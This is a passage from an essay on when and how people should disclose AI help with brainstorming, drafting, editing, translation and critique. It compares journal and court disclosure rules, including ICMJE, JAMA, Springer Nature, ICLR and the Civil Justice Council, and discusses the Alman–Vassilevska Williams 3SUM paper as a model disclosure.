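A colleague's list could anchor the analyst just as easily, but she may not notice the model's influence, which is the best reason to treat the model differently. Kim and colleagues had ten people plan trips, once with a human partner and once with a model. With the model, 25.3% of the utterances that influenced the plan did so indirectly, compared with 14.8% with a person. Human partners more often acknowledged a suggestion and settled the matter within a few turns. Such a small study of trip planning is weak evidence about professional work, but it is a reason to keep better notes when brainstorming with a model than with a colleague.

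The case is different when a model replaces a group of colleagues. *Persona-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Brainstorming* (2025) cites research in which groups with varied backgrounds came up with more diverse ideas. If the analyst would normally have met with a nurse, a statistician and a manager but asked a model instead, the hospital might want to know, even if the model's list was good, because it missed the ideas those colleagues might have offered.

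### Drafting

A model's contribution to a draft can't be judged only by whether its words remain, though people usually assume it can. On that assumption, an analyst has something to disclose if they keep the model's words, but not if they rewrite them all. Kim and colleagues open their paper with two students who illustrate the problem. One types every word of an essay whose central thesis came from a model, while the other dictates every goal and constraint and uses the model "merely as a typist".

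Suppose Ruth asks a model to write the hospital report's section on needless procedures, then rewrites every sentence. Omar decides on the argument, chooses the studies and puts his points in order. He gives all this to the model, which turns it into prose that he barely changes. Software that compared their texts with the model's output would match almost none of Ruth's and nearly all of Omar's.

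Yet much of the model's draft survives Ruth's rewriting. She probably keeps its choice of studies, the order of the argument and the conclusion. She also keeps its omissions, because editing sentence by sentence doesn't remind her of studies the draft left out. The stories that Rajendhran and colleagues collected are an extreme case, in which people wrote all the prose but the plots came from AI. If the hospital wants to know how far to trust the section, Ruth has more to disclose than Omar.

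The employees surveyed by He and colleagues might disagree. They gave an AI equal authorship for turning notes into prose but only secondary authorship for adding new ideas. That may be a fair way to divide credit, since writing up someone's notes can be most of the work, but credit isn't the hospital's main concern.

Omar's case is also simpler than real drafting, because a model asked to write up someone's ideas may change them. Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly assigned 55 of them to be allowed to use a chatbot however they liked. Those who had it generate much of the text were 68.9% more likely to take neither side than people without a chatbot. Those who used it only for information or advice wrote essays much like the control group's.

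The chatbot may not have caused all of that difference. The researchers randomly assigned access to it, but participants chose how heavily to use it, and people with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write the essay. It is more worrying for a signatory that heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as the control group was, even though they rated them as less creative and less in their own voice. Omar could therefore be content with a section that no longer makes his case, so he needs to compare it with his notes.

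Ruth should also check her section, but checking it won't make the argument hers. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which proposes ways to report AI-assisted research in information theory, treats verifying a result separately from contributing it. If a model supplies a key lemma (a smaller result on which a proof depends) and the authors verify it, the paper can receive a high grade for verification, but the lemma remains an AI-assisted contribution. Ruth could likewise write that a model drafted the argument, and that she rewrote it and checked every study it cites.

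Even with a complete record of the conversation, the hospital would not know how much any of this should count. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students, acting as teaching assistants, to review the logs of students who had used AI for an assignment. After seeing much the same evidence, one gave a student a score of 0 and the other left the score at 100. This can happen because, as *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) explains, a record of contributions can't determine whether a contribution was legitimate or should reduce someone's professional credit.

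Senior professionals often sign work that junior colleagues drafted, and clients know it. The hospital might reasonably treat a model's draft the same way, except that a junior colleague can admit to Ruth that she didn't understand one of the 40 studies. A model may write about all of them with equal confidence. If Ruth would have relied on a colleague to point out such problems, she has to look for them herself when a model writes the draft, and the hospital is entitled to ask whether she did.

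### Autocomplete and editing

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) examined a writing assistant that favoured one side of an argument. The assistant's suggestions shifted both what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation of how this happens. Participants writing with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they spent their time evaluating its ideas and never saw the ones it didn't suggest. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, and a neutral tool may have less influence. Still, it suggests that autocomplete can work more like brainstorming than faster typing, so an analyst who lets a model finish a sentence may also be taking the next point from it.

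Using a model to correct finished text seems safer, and many journals don't require authors to disclose it. People usually assume that an author who has already decided what to say can't lose much by having a model tidy the text.

Abdulhai and colleagues tested this with 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A human expert had commented on each essay, and the students had revised their work in response. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three small commercial models, with instructions ranging from general revision to grammar corrections only. They could then compare each model's revision with the student's own.

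The students made modest changes in many different directions. All three models changed the essays more and moved them towards supporting self-driving cars. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns. On a measure of vocabulary change, where 0 means no change, the students' general revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while the model that distorted meaning least averaged 0.476.

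The shared direction matters more than the adjectives, because small corrections that lean the same way add up instead of cancelling out.

Grammar correction can also change how certain a claim sounds. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. The correction that reversed the student's reasoning also deleted "perhaps". In a hospital report, that word might be the only sign that the evidence for a cut-off is weak.

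This evidence has limits. The main measure of meaning compares texts by their embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes to be similar for similar texts. Embeddings reflect style as well as meaning, so a big shift doesn't prove that an essay's claims changed. The models also received the expert's comments on content when told to fix only the grammar, which is a confusing request, although the researchers found that the comments reduced the shifts. The human comparison was with students revising their own essays, and a hired copy editor might have made more changes.

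*Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) also found that when editing arguments, people tended to make self-contained changes that kept the meaning, while models scattered their changes around the text and often altered the meaning notably. *CLEAR* (2025), which tested older models, found that rewriting shortened arguments by between about 5% and 37% on average, which may improve an argument unless the cuts remove its caveats.

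Ziegenbein and colleagues also trained a model to suggest edits one sentence at a time, each of which the writer can accept or reject separately. Two writers, Ruth and Omar, might ask the same model for the same grammar corrections. Ruth goes through a list of changes and accepts 30 of them, while Omar pastes the corrected section over the old one. An exemption for editing makes sense for Ruth, who knows that AI changed only the language. Omar would be guessing if he claimed this, so he can safely rely on the exemption only after comparing the two versions.

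A human copy editor can also change a meaning by accident, but she normally marks her changes and queries passages she finds unclear. If the analyst can get a model to do the same, there is little reason to treat its editing differently. The survey participants would have acknowledged a colleague who corrected the grammar, but not an AI for the same work. That difference seems harmless, because thanks recognize a person's effort and tell the reader almost nothing about the report.

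### Translation

Translation, like editing, changes the words and keeps the ideas, but the author may not be able to read the result. Suppose Ruth and Omar both write their reports in Portuguese and have a model translate them into English. Ruth reads English well and checks the translation line by line. Omar doesn't read English well enough to do that, so he is signing a text whose claims he can't check. He should disclose the translation and name anyone who checked it for him.

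The same goes for the evidence. If three of the 40 studies are in Japanese and the analyst doesn't read Japanese, everything she reports about them depends on the translation. If the report identifies those three studies, a reader who doubts one can check the original.

Reports often name a human translator, who gets credit and can answer questions about a phrase with two possible meanings. A machine translation may give only one of the meanings, with no sign that there was another. That justifies telling readers about a machine translation even where a firm wouldn't name its in-house translator, and keeping the original text available so that someone else can check the translation against it.

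### Criticism of a draft

People tend to think of AI criticism as a safeguard because the model only points out problems and the analyst decides what to do about them. In Abdulhai and colleagues' study, essay writers who used a chatbot for critiques were in the group whose essays resembled the control group's, which is mildly reassuring.

The same researchers compared pairs of reviews, one classed by detection software as human and the other as AI-generated, for about 9,000 papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference. The AI reviews put less weight on clarity and significance, and more on reproducibility and scalability. They also scored the papers a point higher on average. An analyst who revises her draft until a model returns no more criticisms may end up with a report that fits the model's criteria, and the criticism may have been fairly lenient.

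How much it matters that a criticism came from a model depends on whether the writer can check it. If a model flags an error in a column of figures, Ruth can add the column again, and once she has found the mistake, it makes no difference who noticed it first. If Omar takes out his warnings about the evidence because of a model's feedback that they weaken the report, he can't check by calculation whether that was right. He should probably mention the advice or, better, put the warnings back and let the hospital decide.

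Authors thank colleagues for comments on a draft partly out of courtesy, but the thanks also suggest that someone competent has read it. Thanking a model could give the same impression with less justification. A note that an AI reviewed the draft would be more useful if it included what the AI checked for and what the authors changed as a result.

### When people edit the model's work

In October 2026 the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a paper whose central result began with a model, rather than with a person as in all the cases above. Their disclosure is one of the most detailed examples so far of how to describe such a contribution.

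*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives faster methods for two famous problems. The first, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The second, all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. For decades nobody had beaten the textbook methods for either problem by more than a small factor, and much of the field rested on the hypotheses that no substantially faster methods existed. The paper refutes both hypotheses, reducing the time needed for 3SUM on n numbers, for instance, from about n² to n^1.9992.

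They state in the abstract that Claude, Anthropic's model, discovered the algorithm. They describe their own work as having been to "understand, simplify, strengthen, and extend" it, to derive further consequences and to make the presentation accessible. They also take full responsibility for the paper. A section at the end gives the history:

- An Anthropic employee was using an internal model to investigate open problems in cryptography. The model's task was to verify and improve some constructions, but it developed the algorithm instead, in a session with no human input.
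- Anthropic shared the algorithm with the authors in September under a confidentiality agreement, offered them compensation and gave them access to the public version of Claude.
- The core algorithm in the paper is essentially the one they received, with a different presentation and different numerical parameters. They replaced one of the model's steps with known results, and they worked out a version that can answer queries it doesn't know in advance.
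- An internal Anthropic model later certified the main results with Lean, software that checks proofs.
- The authors used Claude throughout for help with writing, figures and checking mathematical details.

If they had disclosed only the last of these, the disclosure would have been true, but almost every reader would have concluded that two mathematicians had made a discovery and a chatbot had helped write it up. The actual disclosure describes the most important contribution in the most detail and covers the writing help in a sentence. It also covers the company's role, including the confidentiality agreement and the offer of money, though the mathematicians don't say whether they accepted the money. These details are relevant for the same reasons Wyeth's payments were, since Anthropic sells Claude and benefits when its model solves a famous problem.

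"AI-proved" would be a poor label for this paper, and "human-proved" would be worse. *From Formulation to Articulation* argues that such labels hide how a result came about and make it harder for other researchers to find the main ideas and build on them. The human contribution to this paper was more than polishing. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other mathematical identities and failed, and that experience must have helped them see which parts of the model's solution were new and which could be replaced with published results.

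Comparing the AI draft with the edited text would also miss some of what people add when they edit AI work. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) deals with audio description, the spoken narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on screen. An editor can improve a description without changing the AI's words, by moving it to a better moment or changing the voice. The researchers therefore measured contributions to timing, playback and delivery as well as to the text.

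If a human colleague had found the 3SUM algorithm, she would have expected to be an author, and leaving her out would have made her a ghost author. With the model left off, the byline lists two humans and doesn't show where the central idea came from, so it was important to state the model's contribution in the abstract, where nearly every reader would see it.

Later papers have already started to omit this information. In November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) wrote in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* that Anthropic had found the algorithms, "as reported by" Alman and Vassilevska Williams. Fischer (2026), in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, wrote that Alman and Vassilevska Williams "gave" a faster algorithm for 3SUM. Their paper does give one, but a student who read only that sentence would probably assume that they had discovered it. Similarly, the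 analyst may carefully disclose the origin of the hospital's cut-off, but the next hospital to adopt it may cite only her name.

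## What journals require, and the dispute over writing assistance

Most academic publishers now require authors to disclose AI use, but they disagree about whether help with language counts, so an author who follows one publisher's rules can still break another's. Manusights' *Journal AI Policies in 2026*, a tracker run by a company that checks manuscripts, covers 49 policies from publishers, societies and individual journals. In October 2026, 44 of the policies required disclosure, three covered only AI used in the research itself, and one did not require disclosure.

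### The rules now in force

ICMJE (2026) added Section V, on AI, to its recommendations in January. Under the section's *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should require authors to disclose at submission "whether they used AI-assisted technologies". Those who did must describe how in both the cover letter and the relevant part of the manuscript. ICMJE gives no exemption for grammar or spelling, but its examples are language models, chatbots and image creators, so it is unclear whether authors must mention a word processor's grammar checker.

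The JAMA Network, which publishes *JAMA* and a group of specialist medical journals, issued much more detailed guidance in August 2026. The guidance includes a table of AI uses and the reasons for banning some of them, according to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026). According to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), a summary for rheumatologists, authors can use AI to check grammar and spelling without disclosing it, but they must disclose AI help with preparing the manuscript, searching the literature or translating.

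JAMA does not allow authors to use AI to generate or format references, or to draft opinion articles, letters to the editor or online comments. Its editors had been receiving more opinion pieces from people with no expertise in the topic, and more citations of papers that don't exist. *2026 AI Guidelines from JAMA* (2026), published by Editage, a company that sells editing services, lists rewriting a paragraph for clarity among the uses that authors must disclose, so the exemption for grammar is narrow.

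The *Science* journals initially banned AI-generated text but lifted the ban in 2023, as Times Higher Education reported in *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers*. Their current rules, as summarized by Manusights, require authors to declare drafting and translation but not language refinement, literature searches or help gathering references. An author can therefore use a model to help gather references for a *Science* paper without disclosing it, but must disclose using one to format the reference list for *JAMA*.

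Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, sorts AI uses by risk. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) classifies polishing the language as green, or permitted. "Extensive copy editing or writing support" is amber, along with drafting explanatory summaries, because it may influence how a paper interprets or frames its findings. Amber uses require human checking and disclosure. The publisher says only that disclosing green uses enhances trust, which makes disclosure sound optional. But its *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* says that AI-assisted copy editing "should be declared", so a cautious author will declare it.

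The red category, which Springer Nature forbids, includes generating analyses or conclusions with AI and "presenting them as human-derived". The hospital's analyst would break this rule if she published the model's cut-off as her own. Disclosing it might not be enough, because one of the publisher's core principles is that AI "must not determine conclusions". However, another red example covers AI-generated core reasoning only when the author doesn't disclose it, which implies that disclosed reasoning is acceptable. Anyone who builds a paper on a model's idea, as Alman and Vassilevska Williams did, would need to ask the editor whether disclosure is enough.

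Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals*, updated in June 2026, requires authors to declare "substantive changes to sentence structure or organization" made with AI, but not basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation. It also exempts AI features in assistive technology that disabled authors use only for accessibility.

The broadest rule came from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference. Its 2026 policy on large language models (LLMs) required authors to disclose "any use of an LLM", including help with grammar. The organisers based this on their code of ethics, under which contributors should expect to receive credit for their work. That is an odd basis for the rule, since LLMs do not expect credit. For 2027, ICLR has added a list of common research tasks that shows whether authors need to disclose using an LLM for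 each one, so it may no longer treat grammar corrections the same way as generated proofs.

| Policy | Language help that authors need not mention | Where the disclosure goes | Detail required |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | None stated | Cover letter and the relevant section | How the authors used AI |
| JAMA Network | Grammar and spelling checks | Acknowledgments; methods for research use; figure legend for charts | Tool, version, maker, dates, what it did and where, acceptance of responsibility |
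| *Science* journals | Language refinement | Cover letter, and acknowledgments or methods | Model name and version, and how authors used it |
| Springer Nature | None, though it only encourages disclosure of polishing in its list of risks | Declaration at the end; methods for research use | Versions, dates, prompts and extent of use |
| Elsevier | Basic grammar, spelling and punctuation checks | Declaration before the references; methods for research use | Tool, purpose and extent of human oversight |
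| ICLR 2026 | None | Paper and submission form | How the authors used the model |

The penalties are much vaguer than the rules. ICMJE warns that nondisclosure may require corrective action and "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances", but doesn't specify the circumstances. ICLR could reject a 2026 submission without review for nondisclosure, and the publisher John Benjamins treats it as possible grounds for rejection.

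Failing to disclose AI use can lead to retraction after publication. In 2025, COPE, which advises journal editors, issued guidelines that recommend retracting papers for misrepresentation. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* quotes "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence" as one example. COPE's list of examples also includes fraud and identity theft. Editors presumably won't retract a sound paper because a model fixed its grammar, but an author couldn't be sure of that from the list alone.

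### One manuscript under several policies

Suppose the analyst turns the hospital report into a research article. A model polishes her introduction and methods, rewriting some sentences so that they read better. It also drafts the discussion from her notes, and she revises the draft. In the acknowledgments she names the model and its version and states that it drafted the discussion. She mentions this in the cover letter too. She doesn't mention the polishing. (Leave the cut-off aside for now, and assume she calculated it herself.)

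Her disclosure satisfies the rules at *Science*, where drafting is disclosed in the acknowledgments and refining language needs no mention. At ICLR in 2026, the same manuscript would have broken the rules because she didn't disclose that she used a language model for polishing. She would also have had to disclose the drafting on the submission form. Springer Nature would expect her to declare the copy editing as well, at the end of the paper.

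Under Elsevier's policy, whether she must disclose the polishing depends on how much the model changed. She would not need to mention punctuation fixes, but she used the model to rewrite whole sentences, so she probably has to add that to her statement. She would also have to move the statement to a separate declaration before the references. Elsevier considers it inappropriate to generate a section "without genuine intellectual contribution from the author", so her notes for the discussion matter. She is within the rules if they contained the argument, but may not be if they amounted to "discuss the results", even if she discloses the model's use honestly.

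The JAMA Network would ask for more about the model, including its maker and the dates she used it, and for a mention of the rewriting. If its editors invited her to turn the discussion into an opinion article, she could no longer have a model draft it, even if she disclosed it.

Manusights warns that authors often send a rejected paper to another publisher and change the journal's name but not the AI statement. The analyst would do better to keep a private record of what the model did to each section and write a new statement from it for each submission. She could also reuse one detailed statement, since journals rarely object to extra detail, but she would still have to put it where each journal requires.

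### A separate statement or the methods section

The policies in the Manusights tracker most often direct authors to disclose AI use in the methods section (31 policies) or the acknowledgments (20). Nine call for a separate AI declaration. Some policies specify more than one location, usually because they treat AI used in the research differently from AI used in the writing.

Weaver and colleagues' consultation offers an argument for describing AI in the methods section, which is that researchers already report their other tools there, alongside the work they used them for. A reader who wants to know where the cut-off came from will look at the passage that explains how the analyst chose it. If the disclosure is on the last page among the funding details, the reader may never connect it with the cut-off. A separate statement can also encourage authors to fill in a form instead of explaining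 their methods, and it may stigmatise AI by giving it a section that no other software has.

But a separate statement is easy to find, and people or software can compare it across thousands of articles. It can also cover uses that don't fit elsewhere in the article, such as the model's criticism of the analyst's draft. That criticism isn't a research method in the usual sense, and few authors would interrupt a results section to mention it. Weaver and colleagues worry that a new section could become permanent and feel obsolete once AI use is normal. That seems a minor problem, because journals can drop a heading more easily than readers can search an article for scattered remarks.

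Disclosing AI use in both a declaration and the methods section can mislead readers if the two aren't linked. Elsevier has authors use a separate declaration for AI that helped prepare the manuscript and the methods section for AI used in the research. If a model heavily corrected the analyst's grammar and also chose the cut-off, her declaration might mention only the language. A hurried reader who saw "generative AI" in the declaration's title would reasonably think it covered everything. Springer Nature avoids this by having authors who used AI in their research add a declaration at the end, which can be a single sentence, directing readers to the methods.

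How journals ask about AI also affects how much authors disclose. ICLR doesn't count its required AI statement for 2027 towards the page limit, because authors short of space will cut the statement before they cut a result. JMIR Publications, which publishes digital health journals, updated its 2023 policy in October 2026 and now asks a dedicated question about generative AI when authors submit or resubmit a paper. It then publishes the disclosure. Asking again at resubmission makes sense because authors may well use a model to revise a paper after reviews arrive.

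### Should authors have to declare that they used no AI?

A statement that no AI was used is less ambiguous than saying nothing about AI. According to Manusights, the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* and *JCI Insight* require a paragraph about AI in every manuscript, with set wording for authors who used none. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, requires an AI Use Statement in every submission for 2027.

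Weaver and colleagues compare this with conflicts of interest, where authors routinely declare that they have none. The comparison is a good one because an author who leaves out a payment can claim to have forgotten it, but one who signs "no conflicts of interest" has made a statement that may turn out to be false. The same would be true of an analyst who signed a null declaration after taking her cut-off from a model. Some journals instead have authors tick a box to accept the publisher's policy, which an author can do without thinking about what she used AI for.

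One objection to null declarations, which state that no AI was used, is that they single out AI, since no journal makes authors declare that they used no spreadsheet. The other is that they add work for authors, reviewers and publishers. A one-sentence declaration adds little work, but wording it accurately is harder. UPI's *AI Disclosure*, the policy of a journal at an Indonesian university, requires authors who used no AI tools to declare that "no generative AI or AI-assisted technologies were used" in preparing the manuscript. Hardly anyone with a modern search engine and word processor could sign that statement if it were taken literally.

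The consultation's proposed wording is more realistic. Authors would declare that they did not use any AI "that meets the threshold for disclosure". Honest authors can make this declaration, but readers learn little from it unless they know the threshold. An author submitting to *Science* could make it after a model had refined every sentence. Journals could fix this by printing the threshold, or a link to it, next to the declaration.

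The consultation also suggests a version for people who did use AI, in which they list their uses and confirm that there were no others above the threshold. This version may be more useful, because partial disclosure is often more misleading than silence. If the analyst disclosed only the grammar corrections, the hospital would probably assume that the model had done nothing else. Although she could defend that disclosure as true, she could not truthfully confirm that it listed every use above the threshold.

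### The case against mandatory disclosure of language help

Hosseini and colleagues think authors should decide for themselves whether to disclose that AI helped with their writing. They define writing assistance more narrowly than this report does, as revising existing text to improve its grammar, style and readability, and they exclude generating new sentences or paragraphs. Hosseini and Kaebnick had both supported mandatory disclosure in papers published in 2023, but say they changed their minds as the tools became more common. Hosseini and colleagues consider three justifications for the requirement and reject each of them for this kind of help.

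The first argument for mandatory disclosure is that it stops researchers from taking credit for a machine's work. Opponents reply that the credit due for language help is shrinking as the tools become part of ordinary software. They compare the tools to the post office, which may be indispensable to a project that collects samples but gets no acknowledgement. They accept that a language model does far more than a dictionary, but argue that a mandate is superfluous because journals can't always detect AI text and so can't enforce it.

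Another justification is that readers can evaluate a paper's claims better if they know where AI was involved. Hosseini and colleagues argue that readers would need to know the tool, the prompt and the exact sentences affected to do this. Few authors would supply all this, and most policies don't require it. COPE and ICMJE ask authors to describe how they used AI but not to mark the passages, which Hosseini and colleagues take as a sign that editors already recognise the problem. The World Association of Medical Editors also asks authors for the prompts they used to generate text, but it too accepts a general statement about where AI was involved.

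The remaining justification is that editors need disclosure to check whether a paper follows their rules. That reason applies when a journal bans something, such as AI-generated images. But no journal had banned AI language help, so an editor who learned of it could check only whether the author had disclosed it.

Disclosure may also do harm. Many researchers use AI because they are writing in a second language, and there is evidence of bias against such authors. An editor or reviewer who reads that AI improved the English may guess that the author isn't a native speaker and judge the paper more harshly. This could undermine double-blind review, in which reviewers aren't supposed to know who wrote a paper. Hosseini and colleagues therefore propose voluntary checkboxes on the submission form, with the answers hidden until the journal publishes the article.

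### Replies

The bias argument is their strongest, but it is a better reason to hide the disclosure during review than to make it voluntary. A journal could require all authors to tick a box if they used AI for language help, and hide the answer from editors and reviewers until it accepted the paper. Reviewers would still need to see uses that affect the science, such as the cut-off, so that they could test them. ICMJE's rule conflicts with this arrangement because it requires authors to disclose all AI use in the cover letter, where the editor sees it first.

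If a disclosure rule is superfluous whenever journals can't reliably detect a breach, journals should also stop requiring authors to disclose AI-drafted sections and AI-supplied numbers, which Hosseini and colleagues don't propose. Journals couldn't detect Wyeth's involvement by reading the articles either, but a disclosure rule still made it harder to claim innocence once the documents came out. But a rule many people ignore puts honest people at a disadvantage, and for something as minor as grammar that may be reason enough to drop it.

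Their proposal also needs a clearer distinction between editing and generating than it has. The student essays that Abdulhai and colleagues tested are evidence against this distinction, and Hosseini and colleagues concede in a footnote that writing assistance can introduce errors and biases. John Benjamins requires authors to declare AI editing and warns them that it may change a text's meaning and voice. The suggested checkboxes also include both editing and generating. "Grammar Check" and "Style Enhancement" fit the definition of writing assistance, but "Content Summarization" and "Finding Examples to Improve Comprehension" would often add new material.

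This matters most for drafting. An author who starts from a model's draft of the discussion may keep its reasoning as well as its sentences, as with Ruth's section on needless procedures. Springer Nature seems to have had this in mind when it rated extensive writing support amber. Hosseini and colleagues would agree that authors should treat drafting differently. But after an afternoon of working with a chatbot, an author may struggle to tell the sentences it improved from those it wrote.

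If a journal exempts "language refinement" and she would rather not mention the model, she can also decide that the whole afternoon's work was refinement. An editor who later suspected that the model had written the discussion section would have to argue about what refinement means. A rule that covers every use would require her to disclose the model whatever she called the work. This is the best argument for ICLR's 2026 rule, though the rule also has a drawback. Editage cites an estimate that about nine in ten biomedical papers showed signs of AI-assisted writing by the end of 2025. If all of them carried a sentence about language help, readers would soon skip it, and might skip the sentence about the cut-off as well.

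Events since 2025 have also weakened two of the arguments. Hosseini and colleagues quoted *Nature*'s exemption for AI copy editing as evidence that mandates were about to collapse, but Springer Nature now tells authors to declare such editing. The JAMA Network has banned AI drafting of opinion articles, so its editors now have a reason to ask whether a model corrected an article or wrote it. A declaration that AI only corrected the grammar would give them a specific claim to hold the author to.

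Together, these replies support a compulsory checkbox for language help, which takes seconds, and a written description of any AI help that went further. They don't justify making authors describe every small correction.

### Focusing on responsibility instead

Some people would avoid the argument about editing by having disclosure focus on who is accountable for the work. Weaver and colleagues consulted researchers about adding a statement to every article that its authors take full responsibility for it, however much AI they used. Supporters think a public promise might make authors check their work more carefully. Critics call the statement redundant, since authors already accept responsibility when they submit, and expect authors to treat it as a formality.

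Elsevier's recommended wording gives the critics some support. Authors fill in the tool's name and their reason for using it, and the set text then states that they "reviewed and edited the content as needed" and take full responsibility. An author who decided that no editing was needed could sign it as truthfully as one who spent a week checking. RheumNow's article on the JAMA rules ends with a similar note, which says that the author used AI to research and organise the article and remains responsible for its accuracy. The note doesn't give the tool's name, version or dates of use, although the article says JAMA requires all three.

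A focus on accountability is more useful when authors have to describe their checks. At the Vancouver conference, participants ranked the verification of AI output as the biggest accountability risk. PLOS, a publisher of open-access journals, already requires authors to explain how they checked what a model produced, according to Manusights. For the polished parts of her article, the analyst could write that she compared each changed sentence with her original. That would reassure a reader more than the name of the model, and it would apply whether the journal called the work refinement, copy editing or rewriting.

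Weaver and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers would find such reports excessive, especially for a paper with dozens of AI uses. Elsevier recommends that authors keep prompts, outputs and evidence of their edits, such as tracked changes, and be ready to show them to an editor who asks. This reduces the burden because the published statement can stay short, and an editor with doubts about the discussion section can still check what the model wrote and what the author changed.

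## Courts and other professions: when taking responsibility replaces disclosure

Journals ask authors to accept responsibility for their work and disclose AI use, but courts often ask lawyers only to accept responsibility. In October 2026 a working group of the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, recommended that lawyers should not have to declare AI help with their arguments, but that witnesses should have to declare that AI did not shape their evidence.

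The argument for dropping disclosure goes like this:

1. The signatory answers for everything in the document, however she produced it.
2. The reader relies only on what the document contains.
3. A reader who relies only on the content, and can hold someone to account for it, gains nothing from knowing how the signatory produced it.

So the reader doesn't need to know about the AI.

Suppose a screening test misses a patient's illness and she sues the hospital. Her lawyer argues that an earlier judgment makes hospitals liable if they ignore new evidence about a test. The argument that taking responsibility can replace disclosure works well here, because the judge can read that judgment. If it supports the lawyer's claim, it doesn't matter whether the lawyer remembered it, found it in a textbook or got it from a model. If it doesn't exist, the judge can punish the lawyer who cited it.

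A nurse then gives a statement that the patient complained of pain twice before going home. Nobody can look that up, so if the court believes it, that is because the nurse was there and remembers it. If a model added "twice" to make the statement sound firmer, the nurse might sign it in good faith, and it might even be true, but the court would no longer be getting her memory. She can accept the blame for the word, but that doesn't make it something she remembers. The second premise is false in this case, because the court relies on where the words came from.

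The hospital's analyst, called as an expert to defend the cut-off, falls somewhere in between. The court can examine her reasons, just as it can examine a lawyer's. But it listens to her because it can't assess the statistics unaided and wants her independent judgement. If a model proposed the cut-off, the other side needs to know so they can ask how she tested it.

### What the Civil Justice Council recommended

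The working group's recommendations follow roughly these lines, but they are not yet rules. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* reports that the group made 15 recommendations and called on the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which makes the rules for the civil courts, to introduce a new practice direction. The committee could still change the recommendations or decline to act.

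The group had published the Civil Justice Council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, in February, and it changed its mind on several points after consulting.

| Document | Interim proposal, February 2026 | Final recommendation, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' statements of case and written arguments | No declaration if a named lawyer takes responsibility | The same |
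| Statement by a witness of fact | For trial statements, the lawyer declares that AI did not generate, alter or rephrase the evidence | The witness declares that AI did not generate or influence the substance |
| Expert report | The expert explains any AI use beyond administrative ones and names the tools | The expert declares AI that generated or influenced the substance, in enough detail for others to test the evidence |

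"Administrative uses" in the interim report meant spelling and grammar correction, transcription, accessibility software and formatting help. The group assumed that these don't generate substantive content. That is usually true, but the grammar correction that deleted "perhaps" from a student's essay would be serious in a witness statement.

The final report handles this better. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026), the group stressed that it was concerned with the result of using AI, not the use itself or the tool. So a witness whose grammar checker had made her sound more certain could not excuse the change by saying the tool was only a grammar checker, though she would have to notice the change first.

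### Why lawyers would not have to declare AI use

The working group's main reason is that a regulated professional is already responsible for these documents. Lawyers in England and Wales must not mislead the court or advance arguments that aren't properly arguable. A lawyer who relies on a fictitious case breaches those duties whether or not she admits that AI generated it. The court can admonish her publicly, make her pay costs, strike out the case or refer her to her regulator. In the worst cases, it can begin contempt proceedings or involve the police.

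The group also doubted that declarations would be practical. AI is becoming part of ordinary legal software, so lawyers may soon struggle to say when they used it. Judges might have to spend time deciding which uses a declaration should cover instead of resolving the dispute. The interim report adds that naming the tool might make readers think responsibility had passed from the lawyer to the software.

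Garfield Law, which the interim report describes, is a near-extreme example of this reasoning. The firm uses an AI platform to produce simple court documents, including the one that sets out a claim. Its regulator allowed this on condition that named solicitors remain accountable for meeting professional standards. If taking responsibility is enough, it need not matter to the court that software wrote nearly every sentence.

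The best argument for making lawyers declare AI use anyway is that a judge or an opponent would know which documents to check first. They would still have to check the cases in the other documents, because a lawyer who is too careless to verify her citations is also likely to forget the declaration. An opponent can also point out many of the faults in bad AI submissions without knowing what produced them, since they are often visible on the page. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes documents that repeat the same point in slightly different words, treat every argument as equally strong and cite real cases for propositions those cases never considered.

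Some American courts do require disclosure. In the federal court for the Northern District of Texas, a brief prepared with generative AI must disclose this on its first page, under a special heading. Magistrate Judge José Arteaga of the Eastern District of Pennsylvania goes much further. Anyone who files a document in his cases must identify the AI-generated portions, name the tool, explain how they used it and certify that they verified every citation. The certification provides most of the protection against invented cases, and a court could require it without the disclosures.

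New York's courts issued a guide on 26 October 2026 that requires attorneys to verify AI output but not to disclose that they used AI, according to *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026) from The Professions Cloud, a site that reviews AI tools for professionals. A Chinese-language news report, 何 (2026), *紐約州法院祭AI指引 律師提交文件須防「幻覺」*, adds that the guide calls for independent checks of every fact, citation and claim, and advises lawyers to keep a written record of those checks. Connecticut's judges imposed a similar duty to verify in June, and Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that breaching it could lead to the loss of the whole case.

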